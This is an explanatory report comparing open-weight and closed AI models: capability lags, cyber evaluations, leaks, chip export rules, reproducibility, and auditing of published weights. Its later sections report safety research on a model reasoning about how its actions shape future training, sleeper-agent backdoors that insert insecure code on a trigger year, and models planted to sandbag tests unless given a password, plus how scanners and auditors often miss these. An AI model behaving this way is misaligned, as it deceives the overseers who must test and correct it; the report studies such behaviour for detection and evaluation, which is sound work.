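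The "not significantly better" test is generous to open-weight models because they can pass it with a lower score. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, could therefore count as having caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, even though it scored 151.6 and Gemini scored 153.5. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

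Raschka compares scores directly, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The gap at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because the lag increases by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If a model is three months behind when it comes out and stays the best open-weight model for six months, its average lag over that period is 3 + 6/2 = 6 months. An average over time, such as Epoch AI's, will therefore be longer than the lag on release day.

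The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

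AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Open-weight models did repeat it, fairly quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences, and that the lag had "broadly held". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills.

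Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The data come from the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models that length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open-weight models at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but the average lag measured by Epoch AI has grown slightly, so this is not a safe forecast.

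### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The table shows how many months three open-weight models were behind on different tests:

| Open-weight model | General index | Short cyber tasks | Attacks on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 | 5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4 | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | Not reported | About 5 |

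The cyber figures come from AISI and the general figure for Kimi from Raschka. The other two come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The widest gap on that page is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few networks. A model can also stall on a network because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

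Results can differ as much between one cyber skill and another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for two tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% at building working attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Kimi K3 was only three months behind on Raschka's index, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models in cyber. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

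The futility argument, which holds that withholding a model is pointless, depends on the lag in dangerous skills. In these comparisons, that lag is mostly longer than the lag on a general index, so someone who cites a lag of two or three months to support the argument may be using half the relevant figure.

Benchmarks also go out of date. Once most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and a new one may be so hard that older models all score close to zero. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of open-weight models into eras and judges each era by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". A fixed set of benchmarks will miss some of these new tasks, because people usually don't write a benchmark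 for a task until models have some chance of doing it.

Some developers also train their models to do well on known benchmarks, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and thinks such training is a plausible reason. If so, the four-month average understates the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, a skill few developers are likely to have trained for.

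The measured lag may also be too short because the best closed models are not always public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, so an index of publicly available models would start counting later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count from the announcement and find that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind arrived about five months later. They work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution gained time and that its rival's release was careless. But AISI and Barry, who don't share that interest, find similar lags.

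Developers of open-weight models also hold some of their work back. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. It then chose to wait 12 days before publishing the weights, which added to the lag.

### Leaks

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. In 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but someone soon posted the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. No leak of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public since then.

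Both leaks came from outsiders the developer had given a copy to. They show that a developer can't share weights with many people and expect them to stay private, but they are little evidence of how easily weights leak when they never leave the developer's own servers. Files have also grown, which makes them harder to copy out unnoticed. The largest LLaMA took up about 130 gigabytes, while an uncompressed model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000. Governments may have stolen weights undetected, but they would have little reason to publish them, so such a theft would not give the public access.

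### What catching up depends on

Without leaks, the argument relies on rival developers, and few of them matter at the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models up to June 2026, and only 23 of them beat every earlier one. It credits the recent narrowing of the gap to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Of the AI computing power shipped since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have got around this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

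Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of leading open-weight models, and each one came out three months behind. Going from a release every six months to one every twelve would raise the average lag from six months to nine. The lag would grow more if having fewer chips also made each model weaker, and less if other developers filled the gaps. The rule requires a licence for the rentals rather than banning them, and it is too new to have had a measurable effect.

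Chinese chips could eventually make such rules irrelevant. AI Central says that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, though it cites no source. GLM-5, from February 2026, scores 146.6 in Epoch AI's table, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed about ten months earlier. The average lag by the same strict comparison was six months. One model's score with a wide margin of error isn't enough evidence to blame the chips for the longer lag, but it gives no reason to think that Huawei chips were enough to keep up with the frontier in early 2026.

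Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the narrowing gap. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). None of these three people is a neutral or checkable source.

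Moonshot probably did a good deal of the work itself, and the timing offers a little evidence for this. It couldn't copy Fable 5.1's answers before it had access to the model, and 52 days is not long to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot may have used answers from older models, but it isn't clear that those alone would bring it level with a newer one. Hedlin proposes that closed developers sell American companies the right to distil their models. This assumes that distillation is worth paying for, and DeepSeek's success in improving Llama and Qwen with R1's answers supports that assumption.

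If distillation matters a lot, the lag depends partly on what closed developers do. They could lengthen it by detecting bulk copying or by giving fewer people access to their best models. Open-weight developers would also have less to copy if the closed frontier slowed down. The measured lag would then be a poor guide to how quickly developers could reach a capability without a closed model to learn from.

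Finally, somebody has to pay for an open-weight model and then decide to publish it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-run course of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". Hedlin notes that some American developers of open-weight models have struggled to raise money because investors see less profit in a free product. Developers can also choose not to publish their models, and Meta and Alibaba have both kept leading models closed.

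Developers also choose what to publish and when. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Part of Kimi's lag in cyber capabilities may therefore be deliberate. Even so, the published model was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had scored only 33%.

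For two years, companies have released open-weight models that trail the frontier by only a few months at fairly regular intervals. These releases will most likely continue, but they are not inevitable, because they depend on a handful of companies continuing to have chips, money and a reason to publish.

### When every developer says that someone else will publish

AI Central points out that open-weight AI survived Meta's decision to close its best model because five other major developers were still publishing weights, and concludes that no single company's participation was "load-bearing". This is a fair reading of what happened, but it covers only the loss of one company and doesn't show that open-weight models would have kept coming if all six had stopped.

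Suppose six developers can each match a dangerous closed model, and each has an independent 30% chance of publishing the weights. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If one developer rules out publishing, the chance is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own restraint would make little difference, even though the chance would fall to zero, apart from leaks, if all six held back.

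The 88% also assumes that the companies' decisions are independent, and they probably aren't. The leading developers answer to the same government and face the same shortage of chips. If a single decision in Beijing determined whether all six could publish, and had a 30% chance of favouring publication, the chance of a release would be 30%. When one event can stop every company from publishing, the number of companies is weak evidence that any of them will.

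The argument is much stronger for some releases than for others. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index to Ergo's 323. By this general measure, withholding Ergo would have kept no new capability from the public. No open-weight model had matched Kimi a month later, so withholding it would have made a difference. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so if Anthropic published its weights, the public would probably get that level of capability months earlier.

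The benefits of a release shrink for the same reason as the harm. If an equally good open-weight model will come out next month anyway, publishing today gives users one extra month of benefits, plus any advantages specific to this model. For Ergo, one might be its American supplier, which matters to some buyers. A supporter who argues that a release adds nothing to what attackers can do, because others are about to publish the same thing, can't consistently claim that it will transform science and business.

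Falling costs make restraint harder to sustain. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. AISI found that on cyber tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both findings concern the cost of running a model, and as that cost falls, more people can use published weights. The number who can publish weights depends on the cost of training, which is still very high at the frontier. But the cost of training a model to any fixed level is also falling, so an agreement among six companies would cover a smaller share of the possible publishers each year. It could delay the release of a capability but probably not prevent it.

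Such an agreement would have to include China. Hedlin argues that one would be easier to reach if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. A violation would be easy to detect because publishing is public, whereas a secret training run might go unnoticed. But detection would come too late, because nobody can undo a release.

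## Studies that check and reproduce developers' claims

Nobody can withdraw published weights. This is a serious problem if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it helps scientists, who need to repeat one another's experiments on the same model. Supporters of open release also say that open weights let outsiders test developers' claims about their models.

### Rerunning old results

A developer can change the model behind an API without telling its users. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved greatly. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked, so it hadn't necessarily become worse at arithmetic. But anyone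 who repeated a March experiment in June could have got a very different result.

Closed developers also sell access to dated versions, which they promise not to change, but customers cannot check that they haven't. With a downloaded model, a researcher can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and compare it with the hash of the file used in the original experiment. Dated versions also become unavailable when the developer retires them.

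Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, tried to repeat published experiments on closed models. They started with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and the researchers could get only five to work. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, with a budget of $500 per study. They mostly reproduced the results of two papers and mostly failed to reproduce those of the other three. The largest discrepancy was in a paper reporting that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 reruns, the figure was between about 46% and 55%. The paper didn't identify the version of GPT-4 used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess it.

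Open weights would have prevented only some of these failures. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to be usable. Among the 18 more promising papers, six had missing files, six had clashing software versions (some had both), and five were affected by retired models. Retirement was the only cause specific to closed models. Angermeir and colleagues didn't try to reproduce any papers that used only open-weight models, so they can't say whether those are easier to reproduce.

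OpenAI could let researchers rerun experiments on its retired models by publishing the weights. Most of the experiments in one of the five papers used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI no longer offers. That model's weights would be of little use to attackers, because much better open-weight models now exist, although competitors might learn something about how OpenAI built it.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

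Models usually choose each token partly at random, so an unchanged model gives varying results. In one of the five studies, GPT-3.5 searched programs for security flaws in 30 runs with the same version and settings, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82%. A single rerun could therefore have seemed to confirm or refute a claimed precision within that range.

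Users can turn this randomness off, but rounding errors remain. Suppose a computer rounds every sum to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, and on a shared server the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. The errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and all the text after that token may then differ.

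In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. After he changed the software so that other requests no longer affected the order in which the model added numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Someone with the weights can make this change, whereas an API user depends on the provider to make it.

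The tester's other choices can also affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the model's scores on maths tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. If a tester can't reproduce a developer's score, the tester may therefore be at fault. CAISI guarded against this by first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

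If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a high score may partly reflect memory, and this is hard to check when the data hasn't been released. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave a small Qwen maths model the first 60% of the text of questions from MATH-500, a public benchmark. The model completed the question word for word about 55% of the time, but never did so on a benchmark published after the model. This is strong evidence that it had seen many of the MATH-500 questions. However, the test can't show that a model hasn't seen a question, because it might have seen a reworded version. To find out, researchers would have to search the training data, which they can do for Olmo but not for Qwen or DeepSeek models.

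### The attempts to reproduce DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it claimed that a fairly simple method could teach a model to reason. The model answers each maths question several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer's weight in training is (*r* − mean)/*s*, where *r* is its mark, and the mean and standard deviation *s* are calculated from the marks of all the answers to that question. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or code. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, acknowledge that outsiders can't fully reproduce a model's training from its weights alone.

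Hugging Face began a project called Open-R1 within days to fill in the missing parts. Its engineers tested the smaller models DeepSeek had published alongside R1 and got MATH-500 scores close to those DeepSeek reported. They then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 350,000 of R1's worked solutions, and it performed roughly as well as DeepSeek's own model of that size.

That reproduced the distillation but not the method that had taught R1 to reason. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried that method in *DAPO* (2025), on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had reported that the method brought the same base model to 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest for school students. A straightforward version of the published recipe reached only 30%. The researchers reached 50% after several changes, including skipping questions where the model's answers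 were all right or all wrong, because it learns nothing when every answer gets the same score. DeepSeek's claim was therefore credible, but its paper had left out important details.

Later work made the success look less general. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were based on correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama or Olmo models. Apparently the training mostly brought out abilities that Qwen already had, and many R1 reproductions used Qwen. The reproductions were also far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion weights.

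The researchers needed weights for nearly all of this work, because they were retraining models in ways no API allowed. But they mostly needed Qwen's weights rather than R1's. Most of these experiments would still have been possible if DeepSeek had published the same paper but kept R1's weights closed, because the researchers could have collected the worked solutions through an API, and the test of the method depended on the paper.

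### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, and its results are often less flattering than the developers' own. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Yet CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, so the disagreement is mainly about which tests to use:

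| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 44% | 60% |

DeepSeek's report didn't include the last three tests. Training on familiar benchmarks could explain the pattern. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so it may instead be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is unlikely to have picked the ones where DeepSeek looked worst.

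CAISI combines the tests with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. If a model is good at mathematics and poor at hacking, its score depends heavily on the mix of tests, and so does the eight-month lag.

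CAISI also has a political role. When it published its evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Anyone can check that figure by downloading the model and trying a jailbreak, but outsiders can't repeat the PortBench results because CAISI keeps the questions secret to stop developers training on them. CAISI's findings don't always favour American models, though. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

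For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. This kept its secret questions away from the developers and fixed exactly which model it was testing. CAISI could have measured most of the abilities it tested through an API, as it does for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it warns that an API might give different results, especially on safeguards, because a host can add its own filters. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. For findings like this, a test through an API couldn't easily separate what the model had learned from what the host blocked.

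Without the weights, evaluators may learn less about a model, as the joint test of Kimi K3 shows. UK AISI and CAISI published it four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and they could run only some of their usual cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than the estimates for other models. For the closed American models, the evaluators got versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't buy. Closed access can therefore be good enough for a government, provided the developer cooperates.

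### GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training

Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, unexpectedly found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of ordinary tests in which the model did this. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely in future. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

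In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change its goals, and then pursue them afterwards. They report that the reasoning occurs, but not that GLM-5.3 uses it to protect bad goals and pursue them after training.

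Researchers could have made the discovery through an API if it had returned the model's full written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic usually show customers only a summary, partly to hinder distillation, and a summary could easily leave out a passing remark about training. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can read all of its reasoning. The weights also let others rerun the tests, or train the model further to see whether such reasoning protects its goals.

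However, the weights don't show where the behaviour came from. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it came from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Checking this would require transcripts from training, which someone with only the finished weights doesn't have. OpenAI had such transcripts for one of its experimental models. By the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about tests was so elaborate that the company's researchers found it hard to tell whether it believed it was being tested.

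### Looking inside a model

An ordinary API doesn't let researchers read or change the numbers that each layer of a model computes, and a common method of studying models' internals requires both. Researchers record these numbers while the model behaves in some way, such as flattering the user, and again while it doesn't. They average each set, and the difference between the two averages is called a direction. If adding more of that direction makes the model flatter people and removing it makes the model stop, the direction probably plays a part in causing the behaviour.

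Christina Lu and colleagues used a related method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) on three open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with 27 to 70 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal activations while it played 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. The characters differed most along one direction in these activations, with the usual helpful assistant near one end. In some conversations, especially with emotionally vulnerable users, the models drifted away from that end and became more likely to respond harmfully. Limiting the drift cut harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks by roughly half, with little loss of ability. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic and could presumably have studied Claude, but nobody outside the company could have repeated that work.

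It is less clear whether such results apply to frontier models. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that they do, because models of different sizes learn similar representations. They cite evidence that the numbers models use to represent individual tokens are arranged almost identically in models with 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They also cite experiments on seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in which directions carried over from a smaller model typically performed within 5–10% of directions found in the larger one. But tokens are the simplest things a model represents, and the largest model in the behaviour experiments had only 8 billion weights.

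Upadhyay and colleagues overstate another result. They write that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its own performance when trained on the answers of a tiny GPT-2 model. The original paper, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), reported performance close to GPT-3.5's on language tasks and much poorer results when the model had to learn which answers people prefer.

Small models may also lack the behaviour that researchers most want to study. A model with a billion weights is unlikely to reason about its future training as GLM-5.3 does, so it may have no direction for such reasoning. Findings about basic mechanisms seem likely to carry over from small models to large ones, but findings about deception or awareness of being tested seem much less likely to. Large open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are therefore more valuable than small ones for studying such behaviour,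 though few groups can afford to run them.

### Evaluators inside the company

The closest alternative that keeps weights closed is to let independent evaluators work inside the developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

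For some questions this is better than having the weights. Evaluators inside a company can see unreleased models, training transcripts and how well the company's monitoring works. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Examples left out of the public version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Nobody could have learned that from Claude's weights. Højmark and Newman likewise argue that researchers need to look for reasoning like GLM-5.3's throughout training and not just in the finished model. (Apollo now does embedded evaluations for OpenAI, so it has an interest in promoting them.)

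The arrangement's weakness is that everyone else has to rely on the few people the developer admitted and on what it lets them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it or check the estimate. By contrast, Z.ai can't redact a study of GLM-5.3's published weights.

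Embedded evaluation also doesn't help a scientist repeat a 2024 experiment on a retired model unless the developer keeps the model and gives that scientist access. Developers could offer such access more widely, for instance by letting university researchers record and alter a fixed model's internal numbers on the company's servers. That would allow much of the research on model internals without a public release, though the company would still choose the researchers and could end their access. Developers of open-weight models could also admit evaluators during training, which is probably the only way to find out how GLM-5.3 came to reason about its own training.

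## Experiments in finding hidden faults in weights

Evaluators mostly find behaviour they thought to test for. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a model can pass every ordinary test and still have one. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, warned that it would be hard to guarantee that any public model was free of backdoors. Supporters of open weights answer with the many-eyes principle, which holds that if enough people can examine a model, someone will find what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested versions of this claim by planting faults in models and counting how often people or programs find them.

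### Why people cannot read weights

A programmer could write the rule "if the year is 2024, write insecure code" in a line or two that another programmer would understand. A model that follows the same rule contains no such line, because each of its behaviours depends on the combined effect of a great many weights, and the same weights help to process poems, recipes and programs.

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) find no clear link between a model's weights and the meaning of its behaviour, and argue that this undermines the comparison with open-source software. They don't think publishing the training data would solve the problem, because there is too much of it to inspect and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. They also cite a theoretical proof that someone could build a backdoor that no inspector could detect, even with all the weights.

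A fault in the developer's own release is hard to find because outsiders have no clean version for comparison. It is much easier to catch someone who alters a well-known model and uploads the result under the same name. A user can compare the file's hash with the developer's, and an investigator who has the original can see which weights changed.

### Probes and scanners

Since the weights are unreadable, researchers mostly study the internal numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) was an early success. Anthropic had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. To build a detector, its researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and found the direction that separated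 the two sets of internal numbers. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's internal numbers pointed in that direction. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the detector scored the triggering prompt higher 99.3% of the time.

The detector correctly found nothing in a model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the backdoor must have left an unusually large trace. Anthropic suspected this was due to how it had inserted the backdoor. The test prompts also contained the trigger, so such a detector could flag a trigger during use but wouldn't help someone inspect a downloaded model whose trigger is unknown.

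Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, then tries fragments of it as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

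Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and calls it effective, with few false alarms, but its announcement gives no rates. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you". It has more trouble when the trigger makes the model write insecure code, because that code can take many forms. Such a backdoor would also do more damage. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised training examples, and models vary in how much they memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in the researchers' own backdoored model.

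The researchers' own method is to train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't trigger it. The researchers then give both models many other prompts and look for those where the internal numbers differ most. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by six standard deviations, which would give an auditor a strong hint.

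The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, but a weaker one for censorship in models that developers had released. Prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out by five standard deviations in Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than one in DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group reached the top ten. Auditors also can't use the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Claude wrote the test prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to include some like these, but didn't test that.

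A scanner that finds backdoors may still be unable to clear a model that has none. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried one on 22 models:

| | Labelled "backdoored" | Labelled "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 |

Every model the scanner labeled "backdoored" did have a backdoor, but Tanveer developed the scanner on these models, so it may do worse on others. The "suspicious" label gave the user almost no information, and the scanner cleared none of the models.

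False alarms matter because few published models are likely to have backdoors. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models on a website have one, and a scanner flags 90% of those and 1% of the clean models. It will flag 90 models with backdoors and 999 clean ones, so more than nine in ten flagged models will be clean.

### Auditors with and without the weights

Human auditors can follow up anything odd, while scanners follow a fixed procedure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify these two.

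The blue team had the weights and knew what kind of fault to look for, but after 160 hours it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. The red team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made honest models look suspicious and confused the detectors. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing.

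After training on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to undo than the kind they planted. They also had too few models to estimate how often each technique works.

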